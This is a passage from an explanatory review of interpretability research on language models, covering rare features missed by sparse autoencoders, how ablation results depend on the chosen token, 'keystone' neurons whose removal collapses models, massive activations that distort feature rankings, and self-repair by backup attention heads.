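The model could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. According to a commenter in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the company's rule of thumb is that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary of about a billion features. By that rule, a dictionary with 12 million live features would usually miss concepts much rarer than one in 12 million tokens.

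Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They showed that ordinary training learns a feature's direction more slowly the less often the feature fires. Roughly speaking, a token on which the feature is absent gives the training process little to correct. They proved that scaling the corrections differently can make rare and common features learn at the same speed, at least close to the right answer. On synthetic data, their method based on this idea detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. It also improved concept detection in Gemma 2 2B, so some of the gap may come from how researchers have trained dictionaries rather than from a fixed limit on what dictionaries can learn.

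The problem also occurs with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on photographs of birds. The feature that best matched "purple underparts" retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts. The researchers attribute the failure to there being too few such birds in the training data.

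Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a dictionary should find in a real model. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial data from 16,384 known features. They trained dictionaries with only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries are also thought to have fewer features than the model has concepts. The best type of dictionary scored about 0.88 at detecting the known features, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

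Dictionaries therefore make mistakes even on data built to suit them. But this test is less informative about very rare concepts, because its rarest features fire about once in 2,000 tokens, 50 times as often as feature A.

Features that fire rarely also don't always represent rare concepts. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an early dictionary in which more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these responded to the same thing, and 95 per cent of them fired together on one input, so it would have been a serious mistake to count them as separate rare concepts.

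### The token where a feature fires hardest

Even when a dictionary contains the feature of interest, the feature may fire on many tokens, and its effect may differ from one to the next. According to Noël, researchers usually measure the effect by ablating the feature at the token where it fires most strongly, and they seldom report which token that was. In his test text, the features of a typical published dictionary each fired at about 100 positions.

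The token on which a feature activates most strongly depends on both the model and the dictionary, because the dictionary computes the activations. In the following invented example, two dictionaries contain nearly the same feature.

| Token | Activation in dictionary 1 | Activation in dictionary 2 | Effect of ablation, in either dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" in a text about rivers | 8 | 7 | 0.02 |
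| "bank" in a text about loans | 7 | 8 | 0.20 |

A researcher using the first dictionary would report an effect of 0.02, and one using the second would report 0.20. They would seem to disagree by a factor of ten about the feature's effect, but they would get the same result if they both measured it at the same token.

Noël trained six TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B from the same random starting point to test how much this matters in practice. Each differed from the standard version in at most one respect, such as a lower learning rate, a different order of training texts, or half as many active features per token. Because the dictionaries shared a starting point, he could treat feature 500, for example, as the same feature in all six. Dictionaries with different random starts share only some of their features, so he could not have compared them one to one.

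On average, any two of the six dictionaries had the same selected token for only 13.9 per cent of features, so most comparisons used different tokens. This was still about four times the 3.5 per cent expected from random selection among the tokens where the feature fired. In a second set of six dictionaries, trained on Gemma 3 1B, the average was 11.3 per cent.

Noël then divided the variation in measured effects into parts. Some features have larger effects than others, and some dictionaries give larger effects overall. He was interested in how the relative effects of particular features differed between dictionaries, as when feature 500 has a much larger effect than feature 501 in one dictionary and a much smaller one in another. He measured the same features twice, first at each dictionary's own strongest tokens and then at tokens where all six dictionaries were active.

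| Model | Disagreement at each dictionary's own tokens | Disagreement at shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% of variance | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% of variance | 2.4% |

The zero means the disagreement was too small to distinguish from none. Most of the apparent difference between dictionaries was a difference between tokens.

Noël's rule for choosing shared tokens may have favoured those where all six dictionaries fired strongly, and so avoided the tokens where disagreement between them was greatest. He tested this with a second rule that drew candidates from the tokens where each dictionary fired most strongly. The disagreement on Gemma 2 2B was still indistinguishable from zero. On Gemma 3 1B it was 6.3 per cent, so roughly half of the original improvement there depended on the first rule.

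Using more text makes the problem worse, because there are more tokens that could be a feature's strongest. As Noël increased the test text for Gemma 2 2B from 96 passages to 384 and then 1,536, agreement on the strongest token fell from 18.1 to 13.9 to 10.0 per cent. The problem extends beyond small dictionaries trained for an experiment. Noël also compared six that Google had released for Gemma 2 2B, matching features by the similarity of their directions. Depending on the pair, the two dictionaries agreed on the strongest token for 30 to 48 per cent of matched features. Agreement reached only about 60 per cent even for features with almost identical directions.

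### A conclusion withdrawn

An earlier version of Noël's paper reported only the measurements at each dictionary's own tokens. Because those measurements disagreed, he concluded that causal importance is not a property of a feature, which would have undermined any attempt to rank features by their average or conditional effects. He withdrew the conclusion after the measurements at shared tokens removed most of the disagreement, and he kept the old figures in an appendix with an explanation of what was wrong with them.

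The corrected result is more encouraging, but it does not mean that one number can describe a feature. In the original analysis of 200 features, differences between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary made up 67.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 16.9 per cent for differences between features. The token's position in the text, the strength of the activation and its rank among the feature's strongest firings together explained 0.5 per cent of the variation between tokens, and Noël could not explain the rest.

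Measuring a feature at a single token therefore gives a weak estimate of its effect when active, even if the same token is used for every dictionary. Averaging over many of the tokens where the feature fires would give a better estimate. Noël suggests that reporting the whole range of effects may be better still.

Rare features are the hardest to compare at shared tokens. The comparison could include only features that fired in all six dictionaries at common positions, which was 55 per cent of those tested on Gemma 2 2B and 35 per cent on Gemma 3 1B. The features that qualified only when Noël added more text fired less often and differed more between dictionaries. On Gemma 3 1B, disagreement at the dictionaries' own tokens made up 32.3 per cent of the variance for these features, compared with 10.6 per cent for those that had qualified from the start. The main comparison also needed six positions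 per feature from a text of about 197,000 tokens, in which a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would have appeared about twice.

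## Neurons and features with very large activations

Some neurons are strongly active on almost any text. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, call a small group of these "keystone neurons". When they switched off 90 of these keystone neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its scores on four benchmarks fell to zero.

### Ninety neurons

Ji and colleagues define a neuron more broadly than most researchers do. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. By that count the model has about 1.2 million neurons, so 90 neurons are 0.0072 per cent of the total.

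They chose the neurons in two stages. First they gave the model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt they averaged the absolute value of every neuron's activation over all the tokens in the model's reply. In each matrix, they kept only the neurons that were among the most active for all four prompts. In the second stage they ranked these neurons by activation and set more and more of them to zero, starting with the most active, testing the model each time.

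The table gives scores in per cent, along with perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

| Neurons removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Maths | Multilingual maths | Programming | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
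| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 | 11.8 |
| 90 neurons with the largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |

Removing neurons at random brought all four scores to zero only after more than a thousand times as many were gone. The choice of prompts made little difference. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five sets of prompts that shared no questions, the resulting groups of neurons overlapped by 97 per cent on average. They found such a group in all 19 models they tested, and the groups ranged in size from 22 to 11,483 neurons.

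Removing random neurons sometimes did harm. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, removing 126 random neurons cut the maths score from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent but left general knowledge unchanged. In a small model from DeepSeek, random removal raised perplexity from 69 to 501, almost as much as removing the keystone neurons did (521), yet the general-knowledge score fell by only two points. The keystone neurons of that model would have looked little more important than random ones if perplexity had been the only measure.

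### What a score of zero means

The general-knowledge test, MMLU, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A model that scores exactly zero must have stopped producing answers that the test could mark, so the score doesn't show whether the model had lost its knowledge. This failure also helps explain why scores on four such different benchmarks collapsed together, since all of them require the model to write an answer.

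In Qwen3-8B, the measured effect of removing keystone neurons depended heavily on the response variable. Without its 126 keystone neurons, the model scored zero on every benchmark, but its perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, an increase of about 8 per cent in prediction loss. Llama reached nearly the same perplexity, 19.0, when it lost about 14,000 random neurons, and it still got half of the general-knowledge questions right.

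The removal destroyed Qwen3-8B's ability to answer questions but did only modest damage to its ability to predict existing text. One possible reason is that a perplexity test supplies the correct preceding text at every step, whereas a model answering a question has to continue from its own output, so a small early error can lead to larger ones.

### Few neurons, but the most active ones

These neurons count as keystones only if their effect is both large and disproportionately large for their abundance. Their effect on the benchmarks is easily large enough. Whether it is disproportionate depends on how abundance is defined.

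If abundance is the number of neurons, the 90 neurons have a community importance of about 13,800 on the general-knowledge test, the highest possible for a group that size. But the ratio means little for such a small group, as with the beetle in the invented meadow. The 90 random neurons have a community importance of about 136, based on a drop of 0.7 points that could easily be chance.

If abundance is measured by activation instead of head count, these neurons resemble a dominant species, more like the grass of a prairie than a starfish, because the researchers selected them for being among the most active in the model. An exact score would require their share of the model's total activation, which the paper does not give. The name "keystone" therefore fits them by head count but is doubtful by activation.

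Because the search started from high activation, it also does not show whether weakly active neurons matter. The random controls do little to settle this. Suppose the model also contained 90 weakly active neurons whose joint removal would destroy it. A random group of 90 neurons would include, on average, 0.0065 of them. Even the random group of 1,408 neurons, whose removal did almost no harm, would include only about 0.1. The controls are good evidence that a typical neuron is dispensable, but they would almost certainly miss a small group of important exceptions.

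### Fixed values do not repair the damage

The 90 neurons appear to do more than supply constants that later layers rely on. If that were all they did, holding them at their usual values would do almost no harm. Ji and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average over a reply, or at its value on the reply's first token. Scores on all four benchmarks were still zero, as they were when the researchers replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix.

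This is surprising because the 90 neurons' activations were unusually large but varied unusually little relative to their average, so fixing them at that average should have had little effect. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the precise activation values at each token. They also found that modestly scaling these activations up or down sharply reduced performance in two Qwen models, while scaling those of random neurons by the same amount mostly did not.

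In another test, they trained only the keystone neurons' weights on 10,000 maths problems. This raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on a set of school maths problems from 29 to 50 per cent, while training every weight raised it to 45 per cent. They did not train an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so the advantage may come from training few weights rather than these particular ones.

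### Three or four neurons, removed together

A year before, a different ranking had produced even smaller groups. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when the input was disturbed. They took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to the numbers that represent it inside the model, and repeated this 100 times. A neuron's score was

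importance = average of |activation on clean input − activation on noisy input|

They then set neurons to zero in order of importance until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Three neurons were enough in six of the 21 models, and no model needed fewer. Zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,400. In Gemma-7B it rose from 10 to 6 × 10²¹, far above the level of random guessing, which means the damaged model gave high probability to wrong tokens. (The paper's abstract attributes this increase of 20 orders of magnitude to the 72-billion-parameter model, but its results give it for Gemma-7B.) Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed the most neurons, 45, which raised its perplexity to 101.

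For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Most damaging one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Most damaging pair | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Most damaging three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

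Removing one neuron at a time would have made all four seem unimportant. The three kangaroo rat species at Portal posed the same problem. Four neurons have only 16 combinations to test, but 90 have too many to test them all. Ji and colleagues removed their 90 neurons as a group, so a handful may account for the whole collapse.

The two papers' totals support that suspicion. Both studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but Ji and colleagues removed 126 neurons and Qin and colleagues only three. They used different criteria for collapse and different rankings. The percentages are even harder to compare, because the model has about 1.2 million neurons by one paper's count and 226 million by the other's.

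Qin and colleagues report that ranking neurons by activation strength worked much worse than their method. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing as many as 1,000 of the most active neurons raised perplexity only modestly. But in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked neurons by activation alone in LLaVA-1.5-7b, which answers questions about images. Removing four or five of the most active neurons left the model producing empty or repetitive text. A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on what the images showed. They ranked its neurons by activation times gradient, so we can't tell whether InstructBLIP is sturdier or the ranking was less effective.

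Ranking neurons by sensitivity may also partly rank them by activation size, because the score measures change in raw units. If noise halves an activation of 1,000, the neuron scores 500, while one that jumps from 1 to 5 scores only 4. Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons are not just neurons with unusually large activations, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't rule out large activations as the explanation, since a computer can represent very large activations accurately.

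### A direction the model needs

The location of the critical neurons also suggests a link to very large activations. Most were in layers near the beginning or end of the network, in the matrix that writes the result of a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, into the model's state. Early feed-forward layers also produce "massive activations", in which a few of the numbers that make up the state become extremely large at a few tokens. These values lead attention heads to concentrate on those tokens, often the first in the text, largely regardless of the tokens' content.

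In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Delisle and Tan tested how much models depend on very large activations. A few enormous values can account for nearly all the variation in a model's states. Suppose one token in 100 lies 1,000 units along some direction, the rest lie near zero on it, and all other variation adds up to a variance of 100. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, or 99 per cent of the total. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a single direction held between about 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. This direction is the first principal component, called "the main direction" here.

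When they deleted this direction from the output of one early feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91, which raised perplexity from 13 to about 55,000. Deleting a random direction changed nothing. Qin and colleagues caused a similar collapse by removing a few neurons, so it is plausible that some of those neurons help produce massive activations.

The main direction has a large effect, but in some models it carries very little information. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing every token's value along this direction with the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Using a separate average for each position in the text left the loss at 2.60. The model depends on a large value at the first token and small ones elsewhere, and the same values work for any text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, even position averages raised the loss from 2.58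 to 4.44.

This is a reason to be cautious about Ji and colleagues' failure to repair Llama with averages. They tried one constant for the whole reply rather than one for each position, so their result does not establish that the exact value at every token matters. But the two papers intervened on different parts of the model, and position averages might have failed for the 90 neurons too.

### How removing one feature breaks a cancellation

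Sparse autoencoders must reconstruct the main direction accurately because it accounts for so much of the variance. A dictionary can do this with one feature that points along that direction, or with several that point only partly along it, provided that their components in other directions cancel.

In a simple example, a state lies 100 units east of the origin, and east is the main direction. Feature 1 points mostly north and slightly east, and feature 2 points mostly south and slightly east. Written as (east, north), their directions are (5/13, 12/13) and (5/13, −12/13), both of length 1. If each has an activation of 130, they contribute (50, 120) and (50, −120), which add up to exactly the original state, (100, 0).

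| Features removed | East | North | Distance from the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 50 | −120 | 130 |
| Feature 2 | 50 | 120 | 130 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When two features have opposing components that cancel, removing one feature does more damage than removing both. The remaining feature's component is no longer cancelled, so it pushes the state far from any that normally occurs in the model. An ablation study would rank each feature as highly important, largely because removing it leaves the other's component uncancelled.

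In general, if each feature makes an angle θ with the main direction and the state lies a units along it, the squared errors are

one removed: a² / (4 cos²θ)
both removed: a²

so removing one is worse whenever cos θ is below 1/2, that is, when the angle exceeds 60 degrees. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the error from removing one feature grows without limit.

The choice of north and south was also arbitrary. Up and down, or any other pair of opposites at right angles to east, would have cancelled just as well. A model's state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so there are a great many equally good solutions. Two training runs that start from different random numbers can therefore rebuild the same direction from entirely different features.

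Delisle and Tan found this in practice. They trained several dictionaries for each of ten models, each from a different random start, and ranked the features by how much setting each one to zero raised the loss. They counted a feature as matched in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In GPT-2, the most important features were the least reproducible. About 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Four other models gave similar results.

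Between 38 and 106 features in each dictionary were responsible, about 1 per cent of those that ever fired. They pointed partly along the main direction, and almost none recurred from one run to the next. In the worst cases, their share of the total ablation damage was more than 60 times what would be proportionate to their number, so they would look like strong keystones by any measure based on the number of features.

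Two further tests support the explanation. The first split each of the top 50 features in GPT-2 into a part along the main direction and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the perpendicular part caused 97.5 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature, while removing only the part along the main direction caused about 1 per cent as much.

The second test compared separate and joint removal of the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B. The figures are increases in loss.

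| Part of the features removed | One at a time, effects added up | All 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feature | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the part along the main direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the part at right angles | 5.07 | 1.98 |

Removing the features one at a time did damage almost entirely by breaking cancellations. Removing them together did a larger share of its damage by depriving the model of the main direction, which it needs. So the group has an effect, but the effect of any one feature depends on which other features that training run happened to produce. Removing otters also does harm by leaving urchins unopposed. Unlike otters and urchins, which exist whether or not anyone studies them, these features belong to the dictionary, and a second dictionary of the same model would lack them.

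### Correcting the ranking

The simplest correction is to leave out the suspect features. Delisle and Tan dropped every feature whose squared cosine with the main direction was at least 0.01, which was 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of live features, and ranked the rest. A more thorough method, which they call bypass, subtracts the main direction from the model's states before training the dictionary and adds it back afterwards. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that had a match in another run.

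| Model | Share of variance in main direction | Original ranking | Suspect features left out | Bypass | All features, original dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 |
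| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 |

After either correction, important features were more reproducible than ordinary ones, but they looked much less important. In GPT-2, ablating one of the original top 50 features raised the loss by 0.097 on average, while ablating one of the new top 50 raised it by 0.013, about a seventh as much.

The corrected rankings were also more useful for controlling a model. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the top 50. This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, but leaving out the suspect features raised the success rate to 9, 32 and 4 per cent, respectively. These rates are low, but the original top 50 had apparently contained nothing that could change the verb.

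Bypass also made the dictionaries more accurate. Replacing Qwen-2.5-7B's real states with the original dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.115, compared with 0.065 with bypass. By the usual measure, the original dictionary had seemed to leave little room for improvement, because it explained 99.96 per cent of the variance. But nearly all of that variance was in the main direction, and the dictionary failed to explain 33 per cent of the variance in other directions.

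A third remedy is to penalise total activation during training. The dictionaries in these tests were TopK dictionaries, which put no limit on how strongly a feature activates. In the sketch, the two slanted features need a total activation of 260, while a single feature pointing east would need 100, so the penalty favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top features with a match rose from 6 to 95 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent.

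### Where the problem is absent

The problem never appeared in an older type of dictionary, which combines a simple activation rule with a penalty on total activation. In every model tested, 95 to 100 per cent of its top features recurred. In the two Gemma 2 models, the problem was absent from the ablation rankings for all five types of dictionary, probably because the main direction holds less of those models' variance. It also disappeared at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the main direction holds only 11 per cent of the variance.

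Llama-3.1-8B had a milder version of this problem. Its massive activations occur almost entirely at the first token, so the features that rebuild the main direction seldom fire elsewhere. Leaving out the first token reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama and had a similar effect in GPT-2. In GPT-2, this alone raised the share of reproducible top features from 5.5 to 70 per cent, without retraining. It would not have helped with Qwen-2.5-7B, where the main direction held 99.7 per cent of the variance even without the first token.

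When Delisle and Tan ranked features by attribution (activation times gradient), the top 50 were about as unstable in GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models as they had been under ablation, and none recurred in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, only 16 per cent recurred, compared with 92 per cent under ablation. A gradient-based ranking that accurately predicts the effects of one dictionary's features may still pick out features that another dictionary would not contain.

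Much of the earlier evidence about ablating features comes from Gemma 2, so broken cancellations probably had little influence on it. Picozzi's finding that activation strength predicts overall disturbance is more likely to have been affected, because it came from Pythia-410M, whose size lies between two of the affected Pythia models. Features that rebuild the main direction have both large activations and large ablation effects, so even a few of them among his 57 features could have strengthened the correlation.

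## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

Ablating an attention head can make it look less important than it is, because other heads may make up for the loss within the same run of the model. A researcher who ablates one head at a time can then find almost no effect from removing a head that normally contributes a lot to the model's output. Broken cancellations cause the opposite error, making some features look more important than they are.

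An attention head moves information from one token to another. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the model's state. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

### Choosing between Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied which name GPT-2 small adds to an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

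"Interpretability in the Wild" identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name "Mary". Some detect that a name, here "John", has occurred twice, and others use this to steer later heads' attention away from it. Three of these later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" lower the score of the name they attend to.

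Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by 5 per cent, far less than expected. Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affected the output, and labelled the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". Four behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and two of those attended equally to both names.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name movers on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups were compensating for part of the loss. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

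Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work without them.

### How much of the effect returns

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary for this kind of repair, because they found similar repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

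The final state of such a model is the sum of the outputs of all its layers, so researchers can calculate each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds directly to the score of a particular token. Ablation measures the layer's total effect, which also includes any resulting changes in what later layers do. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

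McGrath and colleagues gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the score of the model's top choice fell by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. When the replaced layer was an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top choice's score, lowered it less.

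Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others the correct token's score was higher after the ablation than before. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. A single percentage for how much of a head's loss is repaired would therefore poorly predict the repair in any particular sentence.

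### Repair without a replacement

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to normalisation, the step in which a model divides its state by a measure of the state's size before computing the final scores. Ablating a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies whatever is left.

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head would leave 9.5. But if the removal also shrinks the state by a factor of 1.02, normalisation raises the score to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed. Across many layers, this kind of repair amounted to roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough because the percentages were too erratic to average without capping them.

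Repair can also occur because a later component stops counteracting the removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but they differed between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

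Both mechanisms shrink the measured effect of the ablation, but neither is compensation in the strict sense, because nothing has taken over the head's role. Bailey's pocket mouse, by contrast, ate the seeds that the kangaroo rats had left. An ablation score alone is therefore not enough to distinguish either mechanism from a true backup.

### Larger models repaired less

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, on the task with two names. Heads differ in strength between models, so they ablated enough of each model's name-copying heads to remove a similar direct contribution, about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the ablation while holding other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond.

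The table gives the loss in logit difference. A negative loss means that the model favoured the right name slightly more than before.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Loss, all heads free to respond | Loss, backup heads held fixed | Loss, backup and suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
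| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models fully compensated for the removal of their name-copying heads, while in the largest, about two-thirds of the effect reached the output. Much of the difference came from suppression heads, which, like GPT-2's negative name movers, lower the score of the name the model is about to choose. These heads normally reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had more suppression to release when the name-copying heads were removed.

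The largest model still had working backup heads, since holding them fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the responses of all its remaining heads added up to only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads responded in the wrong direction and cancelled most of the benefit, but have not tested this.

The trend also appeared in a second family of models, OPT. The evidence still comes from one task built from sentence templates, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. Even so, it shows that a larger model may depend on a head whose counterpart a small model can do without.

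### What to put in a head's place

These results also depend on what replaces the head's output. Setting it to zero removes the head's contribution entirely, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output as a constant.

Zero can also be far from neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. They put every replacement value v on one scale:

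dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

For a true statement, Δ is the neuron's activation on a matching false statement minus its activation on the true one, and m is their midpoint. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Then m is 4 and Δ is −2. Leaving the activation at 5 gives a dose of 1, setting it to 4 gives 0, and setting it to 3 gives −1. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4, which pushes the model toward "false" much harder than a real false statement would.

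Replacing a head's output with its mean over a set of inputs keeps what is constant across those inputs and removes what varies. This shows how much the model depends on information specific to one input, but the result varies with the inputs chosen for the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Averaging over sentences like the original ones would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

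A mean can also be a value that the head never produces. Copying the head's output from another input avoids this, and shows what would happen if the head behaved as it does on that input. But the copied output also carries information from the other input. If that input is a sentence about Alice, a name mover may start promoting "Alice". Results also vary with the choice of input, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements.

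The choice of what replaces a head's output affects how much repair there is to explain. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that replacing the output with zero shrank the state on every token they examined, while using a mean did so on 98.75 per cent of tokens and using an output from another input did so on 90.66 per cent. For a second head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. This repair is an artefact of normalisation, so it is poor evidence that another head is a backup.

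Some repair remains when researchers control for this. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalisation fixed at its original values, and the backup heads still gained about 80 per cent as much importance as before. Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model, which damaged the heads without switching them off. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so repair does not require complete removal.

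### Removing a head and restoring it

A researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, giving the model an altered sentence and restoring one head's original output. This tests how much the head can do on its own, whereas removal tests whether it is necessary when everything else works normally.

The two tests can give very different results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applied both to GPT-2 small, using sentences with three names as the altered version. Replacing the output of one name mover lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58, nearly nine times as much. That head ranked first in importance among the 144 heads on the restoration test but twelfth on the removal test.

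The two tests disagreed much less when the altered sentence merely swapped the two names. Their rank correlation across all heads was then 0.92, compared with 0.51 for sentences with three names. Small changes to the input limit how much one component's effect can depend on the others.

### Were the backups idle?

Heads labelled "backup" behave quite differently from one another. A true backup would do little until the name movers fail, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each backup head with and without the name movers in place. Three of the four that most resembled name movers had about the same effect either way, which suggests they are ordinary contributors to the task. Another head behaved more like a true backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. A fifth lowered the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers were present and raised it by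 0.24 when they were removed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was present all along. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements, varying the activation of one or two key neurons in steps. They then measured how much each of 81 other components contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line with a clear slope:

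contribution = a + b × dose

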